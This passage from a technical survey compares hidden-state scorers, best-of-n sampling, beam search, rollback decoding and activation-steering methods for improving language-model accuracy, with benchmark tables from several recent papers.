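| Trip planning | 8.1% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Calendar planning | 23.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 86.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| ScienceQA | 92.7% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Average | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.6% |

ReProbe has the better average, but on MATH its search made the model less accurate than no search. Search guided by the reward model also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by 15 points. A search can repeatedly favour steps that its scorer overrates, and a model that is already right more than 90% of the time has far more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. The result also depends on how the scorer is built. A version that read attention weights and token scores, trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, averaged only 70.0%.

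The StrategyQA result is the most relevant to factual questions. Using the same scorer to choose among ten finished solutions gave 88.6%, about eight points less than using it to guide the search. However, the two methods use different amounts of computation, and StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions require several facts, unlike a question about a capital city.

Ni and colleagues report that ReProbe runs 2.6 to 25 times faster than the reward models. They timed only the scoring, not the time taken to generate the solutions, although the project's page presents the figure as the speedup for the whole beam search. If generating the solutions took nine times as long as scoring them with a reward model, a scorer 25 times faster would shorten the whole process by just under 10%. The memory saving is more certain, since the reward models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

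### Removing a claim after the model has written it

Pruning discards alternatives, but a system can also let the model write a claim, check it, and return to an earlier point if the claim fails. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) applies this to models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. It uses greedy decoding with rollback, so it offers no direct evidence about pruning beams.

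When the model names an object for the first time, the system gives the same model the image and asks whether that object is in it. The probability of "yes" makes up 70% of the risk score. The other 30% comes from a linear scorer that reads the hidden state at the first token of the object's name. The system converts both values to ranks among earlier mentions, because the raw probabilities differ greatly between models. If the combined risk is in the top 20%, for example, the system deletes the object's name, bans the word and its variants, and lets the model continue.

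The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images. The original descriptions mentioned 1,232 real objects.

| Method | Share refused | Descriptions with a false object | False objects | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 50.0% | 431 | 0 |
| Hidden-state scorer only | 20% | 35.0% | 223 | 90 |
| Model's own answer only | 20% | 30.6% | 210 | 76 |
| Both | 20% | 29.2% | 183 | 50 |
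| Both | 40% | 6.6% | 35 | 276 |

The hidden-state scorer alone almost halves the number of false objects, but asking the model works better and loses fewer real objects. Combining the two works better still, so the hidden states add some information that the model's answer lacks. A stricter setting that refuses 40% of mentions removes 92% of the false objects but also 22% of the real ones.

Wang and Lai trained the scorer without human-labelled examples. They computed four measures from the hidden states, such as how much a state changes when a grey image replaces the real one. They then labelled the most suspicious mentions as false and the least suspicious as real, and used these provisional labels for training. They did use labelled images to choose the layers.

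A ban can also lead the model to make errors that the system does not check for. In one description, the model replaced a banned "toaster" with a "blender" that was not in the image either. When Qwen3-VL-8B described 500 images, checking only a standard list of objects removed the false objects on that list, but the number of false objects outside it rose from 153 to 210. Checking a much wider list reduced the total number of false objects from 312 to 9, but the descriptions also lost 24% of the real objects.

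This rollback method suits image descriptions because the image provides evidence to check against and the model can leave out a doubtful object. But an answer to a question about Australia's capital has to name a city. If the system rejects "Sydney" and bans it, greedy decoding moves on to "Canberra", the next most probable name, and the process repeats until a name passes the check. Youssef and colleagues applied the same rule to a ready-made list of fillers, so rollback has little advantage over reranking for one-word answers.

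## How does it compare with best-of-n sampling?

The designer of a system that chooses between several answers must decide how to generate the candidates, by beam search or random sampling, and separately how to pick one. The choice can be made by a hidden-state scorer, the model's own probabilities, a majority vote, the model's judgement of its answers, or a reward model, which is a separate model trained to score text. Best-of-n sampling specifies only how to generate the candidates. Orgad and colleagues combined it with a hidden-state scorer when they used a probe to choose among 30 random samples.

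Most selectors work with either beam-search candidates or samples. A majority vote does not work on raw beams, because every beam is a different string and would get one vote. Choosing the most probable beam is ordinary beam search.

### Beams or random samples

If a model gives a correct answer probability p, the chance that n independent samples include it is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that n independent samples include an answer with probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an answer with probability 0.05, this is 23% with five samples and reaches 90% with 45. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives this formula with p as a model's accuracy per sample, but it holds only for one question at a time. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, random samples were right 13.3% of the time on average. Using that average for p, the formula predicts that 1,000 samples per question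 would include a correct answer for nearly 100% of questions. The measured figure was 44.3%, because the model almost never produced the correct answer to many of the questions.

A beam of width 5 always contains an answer with probability 0.05 if that answer is among the five most probable and its opening survives every round of pruning. A search of width k is certain to keep any answer with a probability above 1/(k + 1), provided it ranks by total probability and runs until every beam is finished. The partial answers competing at any step exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and at most k of them can be above 1/(k + 1). An answer's opening is at least as probable as the whole answer, so the opening of any answer above the threshold is always among the k that are kept. The threshold is about 0.167 for width 5, and guaranteeing an answer with probability 0.05 takes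 a width of 20.

Beam search can miss even the most probable answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.05 and its first token has probability 0.06. Five other first tokens have probability 0.15 each, but each leads to many different answers, none with a probability above 0.03. A beam of width 5 keeps those five tokens and drops the correct answer at the first step. Five random samples would include the correct answer 23% of the time.

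Random sampling also has a weakness, because it often draws the same answer again. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* measured this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the ten samples repeated an earlier one. At 40%, ten samples give six different candidates. Repeats don't raise the chance that the candidates include a correct answer, although a majority vote depends on them.

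The study aimed to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer, so it did not test whether beams or samples lead to better choices. One of its measures was the average difference in meaning between the model's answer and the alternatives it might have given. Estimating this from ten beams, weighted by their probabilities, worked better than using ten samples. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over six datasets was 0.417 with beams and 0.379 with samples, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect at finding the answers to reject.

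The paper also gives a condition under which n beams should produce a more accurate estimate than n samples. The beams' total probability m must satisfy

m > 1 − 1/(2√n)

which is 0.842 for ten candidates. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met this condition, or 30% to 40% of those with answers of up to three tokens. For most questions, then, more than 15% of the probability lay outside the ten beams, where a correct answer could also be.

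The condition does not guarantee that beams are more accurate, because the proof assumes that the samples vary as much as possible, and sampling is more accurate when they vary less. Suppose ten beams are all wordings of one answer with a total probability of 0.85, and everything outside them means something else. The true average difference is 0.15. The beams give an estimate of 0, which is off by 0.15, while the typical error of ten samples is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 10) ≈ 0.11. Beams are more accurate in every case if m > n/(n + 1), which is 0.909 for ten candidates. The measured improvements do not depend on the proof, but the example shows that beams can do worse than sampling when they all give the same answer.

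### When beams are near-copies

Beam search treats two wordings of the same answer as separate candidates. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers in full sentences, naming Sydney with probability 0.90 and Canberra with probability 0.05. Three choices of wording, such as whether to add "Australia", each have two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so there are eight versions of each answer. The least probable Sydney version has probability 0.90 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.024, and the most probable Canberra version has probability 0.05 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.017. A beam of width 8 therefore returns Sydney eight times, whereas eight random samples would include Canberra at least once 34% of the time.

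Longer answers leave more room for such variations. In the uncertainty study, repeats among the samples fell to about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more, and the advantage of beams became negligible at about seven tokens. In the same study, diverse beam search, which penalises beams for resembling one another, generally did worse than ordinary beam search. Pools that combined beams with samples of other answers sometimes did better, though the best mix differed between models and datasets.

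For answers of one to four tokens, such as "Canberra", beam search builds a pool of candidate answers more efficiently than sampling. If the model answers in full sentences, a designer could ask it for only the short answer, merge beams that mean the same thing, or switch to sampling.

### Scorers for mathematics and code

Four recent studies compare hidden-state scorers with other selectors on the same pools of candidate answers. All four use randomly sampled answers and test on mathematics, and one also tests on programming.

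*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) trained boosted decision trees on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Its scorer, LiLaVe, scores the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers and averages the 80 scores. *SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network that chooses from 16 samples using only the final token's hidden state at the second-to-last layer.

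The other two scorers read the last token of each reasoning step. *TrajSelector* uses a language model with 600 million parameters to choose from 16 or 32 solutions by Qwen3-8B. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained with the pairwise loss, to choose from eight solutions by Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Against probability and the model's own judgement

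Piotrowski and colleagues measured how well LiLaVe separates right from wrong solutions. They compared it with the probabilities of the last few tokens, the model's own confidence rating from 1 to 10, and two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. One reward model was trained on solutions by Mistral-7B and the other on solutions by DeepSeekMath. The table shows the AUC for each method.

| Benchmark | Token probabilities | Own rating | LiLaVe | Reward model (Mistral) | Reward model (DeepSeekMath) |
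|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic, reworded GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The same with two added clauses | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe has a higher AUC than the probabilities and the self-ratings on every benchmark. But the AUC compares answers to different questions, so a scorer can also raise it by recognising easy questions. LiLaVe seems to do this to some extent. Classifiers that used only the first few tokens of a solution, before the model had worked anything out, still beat chance, most clearly on MATH.

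Shyamal and colleagues tested how well a hidden-state scorer chooses between answers. Their baselines included several confidence scores computed from the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. These scores often did little better than a random choice. The hidden-state scorer beat the best of them in 12 of 14 tests, by up to 9.1 percentage points. Both exceptions were on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest with only 30 problems a year.

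Probability is more useful for short factual answers than for long solutions. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, picking the most probable sample achieved most of the probe's improvement over picking at random. A long solution contains hundreds of tokens whose probabilities reflect its wording and are a poor guide to whether the result is correct. A scorer is therefore likely to improve on probability more in mathematics than on questions such as what Australia's capital is.

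### Against a majority vote

Piotrowski and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem. With larger pools, picking the solution with the highest LiLaVe score did worse than a plain majority vote, even though LiLaVe had a good AUC. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that LiLaVe scores highly.

Using the scores as weights in the vote worked better. Each final answer a receives the total

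S(a) = sum of s over the solutions that end in a

and the answer with the highest total wins. Two solutions that score 0.5 each and agree will outvote one solution that scores 0.9, so a single mistake by the scorer matters less. This was the best method on all four benchmarks at every pool size, although on GSM-Symbolic it was only slightly better than the plain vote.

Shyamal and colleagues also found that weighted voting improved their results. The table gives accuracy with 16 samples for three of their models. KodCode is a set of programming tasks, where a vote is hard to define because two correct programs can look completely different.

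| Test | Model | Best confidence score | 1.5B reward model | Scorer's first choice | Weighted vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.2% | 41.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% | 68.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 94.0% | 97.8% |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.3% | 37.8% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 57.8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
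| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.0% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| KodCode | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.3% | 64.5% | 67.1% | – | 90.8% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 83.8% | 82.5% | 86.8% | – | 94.5% |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.0% | 84.6% | 88.2% | – | 93.7% |

The weighted vote beats the scorer's first choice in all six mathematics rows. The table has no column for a plain vote, so it does not show how much of that improvement comes from the scorer and how much from voting.

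*TrajSelector* reports a direct comparison on six sets of contest problems. In total, over the 260 problems, the scorer's first choice among 32 solutions was correct on 137, compared with 124 for the majority vote, 104 for a random choice and 168 for the oracle. The scorer closed about 30% of the gap between the vote and the oracle. With 16 solutions, it was correct on 130 problems and the vote on 122.

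A scorer can also reduce the number of samples that a vote needs. Piotrowski and colleagues had Llama write one solution, returned it if LiLaVe's score was above a threshold, and otherwise drew more samples and took a majority vote. For small sampling budgets, this was more accurate than always voting. The method needs scores that are comparable across questions, so the cross-question AUC is relevant, and a scorer trained only on pairs of answers to the same question would not be suitable.

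### Against reward models

Reward models score the finished text and don't need access to the language model's hidden states. How well a hidden-state scorer performs compared with a reward model depends on the reward model's size and on whether its training suits the task.

In *TrajSelector*'s test with 32 solutions, the hidden-state scorer was correct on 137 of the 260 problems, and the best of seven reward models was correct on 127. The other six reward models did worse than the majority vote, and one was barely better than a random choice. Most of the seven had about 7 billion parameters. None had been trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions, whereas the hidden-state scorer had learned from 133,000 training examples built from them.

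Shyamal and colleagues' scorer beat a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model in 11 of 14 tests. In a separate comparison, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model beat the scorer on all three mathematics sets, including by 85.7% to 80.4% on MATH-500. Similarly, Li and Zhu's scorer matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-based scorer in 15 of 16 settings and almost matched a 7-billion-parameter reward model on GSM8K, but it trailed the reward model on harder problems.

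To check whether the hidden states were responsible, Li and Zhu also trained a version of their scorer that used only text. It ranked right and wrong solutions to the same problem barely better than chance, with an average within-question AUC of 0.519. Its choices were still correct 82.2% of the time, presumably because most solutions in the pools were correct. High accuracy after selection is therefore evidence of a good selector only when compared with the accuracy of a random choice from the same pool.

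Shyamal and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of their language models to act as judges, predicting whether a solution was correct. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. Their small scorer was more accurate than these judges in four of ten comparisons. On AIME with GPT-OSS-20B, the scorer's accuracy was 89.8% and the judge's was 94.8%, although the paper's text describes that result as a tie.

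### A correct solution and a true answer

Although there are many of these results, they are limited evidence about factual questions, because a worked solution contains evidence about its own correctness. Any reader who can multiply can find the error in the line "7 × 8 = 54". The answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital has no steps to check, so a scorer has to rely on what the language model has stored about Australia.

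Piotrowski and colleagues passed solutions by Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, through Llama and scored them from Llama's hidden states. The AUC was never more than 0.02 below that of a scorer that read Phi's own states, and on one benchmark it was 0.04 higher. When Han and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o mini's factual claims, the AUC with the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.09 lower than on Llama's own claims. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the idea that a second model can check a calculation more easily than it can supply a missing fact.

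Voting also works differently on factual questions than in mathematics. Slips in arithmetic tend to produce many different wrong results, so the correct one can win with a minority of the samples. A common misconception produces the same wrong answer each time, or nearly so, as when Mistral named "Caerleon" in 29 of 30 samples. A vote then picks the wrong answer, so a hidden-state scorer may be more useful in such cases than in mathematics.

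Even within mathematics, a scorer may not transfer to a new kind of problem. LiLaVe trained on GSM8K reached an AUC of 0.84 on MATH, but LiLaVe trained on MATH reached only 0.53 on linear equations, close to chance.

### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

An extra candidate can be the correct answer that the pool lacked, or a wrong answer that the scorer ranks first. Coverage, the chance that the pool contains the correct answer, grows more slowly with each sample, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns for reward models. If the correct answer has probability 0.05, the first five samples add 23 percentage points of coverage, while going from 25 to 30 samples adds only six.

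If a correct candidate has an independent 90% chance of outscoring each wrong one, its chance of outscoring all of them is 66% with four wrong candidates, 39% with nine and 5% with 29. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a correct candidate that outscores one wrong candidate probably has a high score and is more likely to outscore the next. If all scores instead follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a correct candidate still outscores a single wrong one 90% of the time, its chance is 74% with four wrong candidates, 61% with nine and 43% with 29.

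The table combines these figures with coverage for an answer with probability 0.05. It assumes that the pool contains at most one correct candidate and that all the wrong ones are different.

| Pool size | Coverage | Correct candidate wins, independent | Correct choice overall | Correct candidate wins, bell curves | Correct choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 66% | 15% | 74% | 17% |
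| 10 | 40% | 39% | 16% | 61% | 25% |
| 30 | 79% | 5% | 4% | 43% | 33% |

If the pairwise comparisons are independent, accuracy peaks at 16% with eight candidates and then falls sharply, but if the scores follow bell curves, accuracy is still rising at 30 candidates. The same pairwise accuracy of 90% can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about pool size, so a designer has to measure the effect on development questions. The table also does not account for random samples that contain the correct answer several times, which may improve its chances of being chosen.

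Widening the beam does the most harm on easy questions. If the correct answer already ranks first among five beams, widening the search to 30 can add as many as 25 wrong answers that the scorer could choose, with no benefit because the correct answer was already a candidate.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours those the scorer overrates, a problem known in work on reward models as over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says accuracy levels off or falls at roughly 64 to 256 samples, but this is a rule of thumb, and hidden-state scorers do not all follow it. The answer LiLaVe scored highest fell behind the majority vote within 16 samples. With Shyamal and colleagues' scorer,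 results on code kept improving up to 16 samples, but results on some mathematics tests levelled off or got worse, especially with smaller models. *TrajSelector* reports improvement up to 64 samples.

Several changes to the selection rule can limit the damage. With a weighted vote, the scorer would have to overrate several agreeing solutions, not just one. The combined rule, log p + λ log s, makes it harder for an improbable candidate to win on a single inflated score. Another option is to average several scorers. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and they are too expensive for most organisations. Linear probes have only about 4,000 weights each, so using several takes little compute, but probes trained on the same answers may well make the same mistakes.

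### What each selector costs

Generating n samples takes about as much computation as a beam search of width n. Different machines can generate samples independently, whereas a beam search has to compare all its beams at every step. Beam search returns the same candidates every time, so its results are easier to reproduce.

The selectors differ far more in speed. Shyamal and colleagues measured scoring times of 0.15 to 0.3 milliseconds for their scorer and 25 to 189 milliseconds for the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. Piotrowski and colleagues' scorer took 3.4 seconds on a laptop to score solutions to 1,319 GSM8K problems, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

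These ratios, like the speedup reported for ReProbe, exclude the time the language model takes to write the solutions. Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that, with generation included, their scorer at most doubles the speed of the whole process if the reward model and the generator are similar in size. They also warn that extracting the hidden states can slow generation considerably. The hardware saving is more dependable, because a small scorer removes the need for a second GPU to hold a second large model.

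| Selector | Access needed | Labelled answers for training | Extra work per candidate | Works on raw beams? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | token probabilities | none | almost none | yes, as ordinary beam search |
| Majority vote | text | none | comparing final answers | no |
| Model's own judgement | text | none | another call to the language model | yes |
| Small hidden-state scorer | hidden states | a few thousand | up to a few milliseconds, plus extracting the states | yes |
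| *TrajSelector* | hidden states | 133,000 | a pass through a 0.6B model | untested |
| Text reward model | text | 114,000 to over 250,000 in the studies above | a pass through a model of 1.5B to 8B | yes |

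## How does it compare with steering the model as it writes?

Reranking picks one of the answers the model has already written. Steering changes the model's computation during generation so that the model writes something different, and it usually produces only one answer per question. Neither approach changes the model's weights, and some steering methods begin by training the same kind of probe that a reranker uses.

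### Adding a direction to the hidden states

One way to steer is to add a vector to the hidden states at every step of generation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that tends to point from false answers towards true ones, and α is the strength of the push. The standard example is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from 2023. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. ITI trains a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token of answers marked right or wrong. It keeps the few heads whose probes are most accurate on validation data, and adds α times each probe's weights w to its head's output. A common alternative for v is the average vector for true answers minus the average for false ones.

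With v = w, steering always raises the probe's score, because w · (h + αw) = w · h + α‖w‖². The effect on the text depends on how the later layers process the change, and adding a direction that predicts correctness may not make the model's answers more correct.

In the Canberra example, the first token had probability 0.50 for "Sydney" and 0.30 for "Canberra". Suppose that each unit of α adds 0.1 to the score the model uses to compute the probability of "Canberra" and leaves the other scores unchanged. Greedy decoding then switches to "Canberra" once 0.1α exceeds log(0.50/0.30) ≈ 0.51, which requires α above about 5. If steering raised the score for "Volvo" at the same rate in the Volvo case, 0.1α would have to exceed log(0.761/0.012) ≈ 4.15 for "Volvo" to overtake "BMW", which requires α above 41.

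In real models, the steering strength that works also varies by question. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues applied ITI to Llama-2-7B-Chat at strengths from 5 to 25 and found that the correct answer appeared in a different range for each question. None of these strengths produced the correct answer to "What flag is red and has a gold star?"

### Changing the next-token scores

Other methods leave the hidden states alone and change the scores of the possible next tokens. DoLa, also from 2023, compares the model's final layer with an earlier one. Reading next-token probabilities from both layers gives, in the simplest form,

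score(token) = log p_final(token) − log p_early(token)

which favours tokens that became more probable in the later layers. The idea is that later layers contribute factual knowledge, while earlier ones already favour whatever sounds plausible. Suppose the early layer gives "Sydney" 0.60, "Canberra" 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.25. With the final probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the scores are −0.18, 0.69 and −0.22, and the model writes "Canberra". But a nonsensical token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 would score 2.30, so a method like this also has to exclude tokens that the final layer considers very improbable.

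*Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) takes the adjustment from examples instead of from an earlier layer. The researchers run correct answers through the model and store its next-token scores after every stretch of eight tokens. Ten examples from TruthfulQA give 313 entries. At each step of a new answer, the system finds the stored stretches that resemble the last eight tokens, averages their scores, and adds a multiple of the average to the model's own scores. In the paper's illustration, this changes the word after "The" from "Yeti", which greedy decoding picks, to "coelacanth".

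The adjustment mostly changes tokens when the model is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changed 37% of tokens in the most uncertain quarter of steps and almost none in the least uncertain half.

### Newer ways to choose the direction, the place and the strength

Recent methods replace one or more of ITI's fixed choices. TruthFlow, by Wang and colleagues, computes a separate direction for each question. For every training question, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of a wrong answer from that of the right one, which gives a correction vector d. They then trained a flow-matching model, a kind of generative network, to turn the hidden state h at the end of the question into d. It learns from points on the straight line between the two,

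z_t = (1 − t)h + td

by predicting the direction of travel, d − h. For a new question, the system starts at h, follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1, and keeps only the part of the result that lies along the main directions shared by the training corrections. It adds a multiple of this vector to every token at one layer.

Wang and colleagues trained on 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 409. The table shows GPT-4's combined score for truth and informativeness.

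| Model | Unsteered | ITI | DoLa | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.6% | 43.1% | 45.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.8% | 47.4% | 50.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74.4% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 70.0% | 64.3% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.3% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 73.4% |

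TruthFlow improved all six models, but the gains ranged from 1 to 15 points. With Llama 3, the question-specific vectors added only 0.2 points until the researchers restricted them to the shared directions, which added another 13. This weakens the argument that each question needs its own correction. The gains were also smaller outside TruthfulQA. With training on TruthfulQA, Llama 3's score rose from 55.4% to 56.5% on TriviaQA and did not change on HaluEval, a set of questions designed to test for hallucinations.

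*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still steers along the difference between averages but improves the choice of attention heads. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses the head's vector into a sequence of codes. Two other networks learn which sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. An answer's score is the log-ratio of the probabilities from these two networks, and REAL ranks the heads by the AUC of this score. It steers the 48 best heads, and steers those with a higher AUC more strongly. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ITI and REAL chose almost entirely different heads.

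Zhan and colleagues report improvements of up to 81.5% over ITI, but this overstates the benefit because ITI can score below the unsteered model. On TruthfulQA's MC1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.2% unsteered, 24.5% with ITI and 44.4% with REAL, so REAL improved on the unsteered model by about 4 points. In free-form answers judged by GPT-5-mini, the same model's combined score rose from 17.2% to 32.1%.

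Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, let the strength depend on the current hidden state. Their controller measures how far the state h entering a layer is from a target amount β of the truthful direction v, a vector of length 1. It then adds to the layer's output

u = (β − v · h) K v

where K is a matrix computed in advance for each layer. If the state has already reached the target, u is zero, whereas ITI would keep pushing. To find K, the researchers approximate each layer by a linear function and solve a standard problem from control engineering, which penalises both missing the target and making large changes. They found that the approximation holds well enough across inputs for the system to reuse the same matrices throughout.

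They graded TruthfulQA answers with two fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, and used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check for side effects.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | Linear control | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, linear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6% | 47.5% | 67.8% | 51.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2% | 57.0% | 76.3% | 78.8% | 71.7% |
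| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 84.7% | 82.8% | 75.4% |

The gains on TruthfulQA are large, but the two bigger models lost about 7 points on MMLU. ODESteer, another steering method in the same test, raised Qwen-2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score to 71.6% and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. A designer could switch steering off for questions that don't need it, but would first have to recognise those questions.

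We can't tell from these figures which steering method is best, because the groups used the same name for different measurements. Unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat had a combined score of 44.6% in Wang and colleagues' test, where GPT-4 judged 90% of its answers informative, but 1.8% in Zhan and colleagues' test, where GPT-5-mini judged 5% informative. A method's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the unsteered score from the same paper.

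### The same method on different models

Many later papers use ITI and DoLa as baselines, so their results give some idea of how reliably steering works. Wang, Zhan and Skifstad and their colleagues compare ITI with an unsteered model 17 times in their main TruthfulQA tables. ITI scored lower in ten of those comparisons.

Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on Qwen and Llama 3.1 because these models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B also use grouped-query attention, and ITI improved both in Wang and colleagues' test. The steering strength also matters. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhan and colleagues measured an MC1 of 28.5% without steering, 35.2% with ITI at strength 10, and 26.1% at strength 20. Researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune ITI carefully,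 so some of the ten failures may come from poor settings.

DoLa's results vary just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 417 TruthfulQA questions, with a model from Cohere as the judge. Qwen2.5-3B's combined score was 41.1% with both DoLa and greedy decoding. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, DoLa added 0.2 to 1.0 points. Retrieval-augmented decoding added 2.2 to 5.0 points on the same four models, although its stored examples came from other TruthfulQA questions. With examples from WikiQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, it added 0.4 to 3.8 points.

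Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) ran DoLa on TruthfulQA in *Listen to the Layers*, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. They also counted how often the model replied "I have no comment".

| Model | Combined score, greedy | Combined score, DoLa | Refusals, greedy | Refusals, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8% | 44.1% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.9% | 48.7% | 20.3% | 20.8% |
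| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 32.1% | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2% | 34.3% | 18.8% | 43.5% |

DoLa clearly helped only the Llama model. On Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the share of truthful answers from 69.0% to 82.8%, but the share of informative answers fell from 61.9% to 33.3% because the model declined to answer more than half of the questions. With DoLa, the same model's share of exact answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, also fell from 48.3% to 39.0%, even though the prompt included the relevant text.

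DoLa raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1 point in one study and lowered it by more than 10 in the other. Nguyen and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version and a different judge, and the two teams may also have contrasted different layers. A published gain may not carry over even to a closely related model.

### Choosing among steered answers

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' method, LITO, combines steering with selection. It uses ITI to generate five answers to each question, at steering strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and averages the final layer's hidden states over each answer's tokens. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order, takes the five averages from weakest steering to strongest and outputs a probability that each answer is correct.

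LITO discards every answer whose probability of being correct, as estimated from the hidden states, is 0.5 or less. From the rest, it returns the one to which the language model gave the highest length-normalised probability. If it has discarded all five answers, it replies "I have no comment". Under this rule, the published probe scores for the Volvo question would lead to that reply.

To train the LSTM, the researchers generated steered answers to about 3,000 questions from each of three short-answer datasets and 408 from TruthfulQA. A model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another marked the short answers, and GPT-4 marked the TruthfulQA ones. They evaluated LITO with

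TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and truthfulness also counts refusals as successes. The table gives this score for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Dataset | Unsteered | Best fixed strength | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Most confident, or decline | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
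| SciQ, science | 65.4 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

The second column of scores is a demanding baseline, because the researchers picked the best of the five strengths after seeing the test results. LITO still beat it in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though by very little in several. The largest gains came on the two GPT-2 models, which date from 2019.

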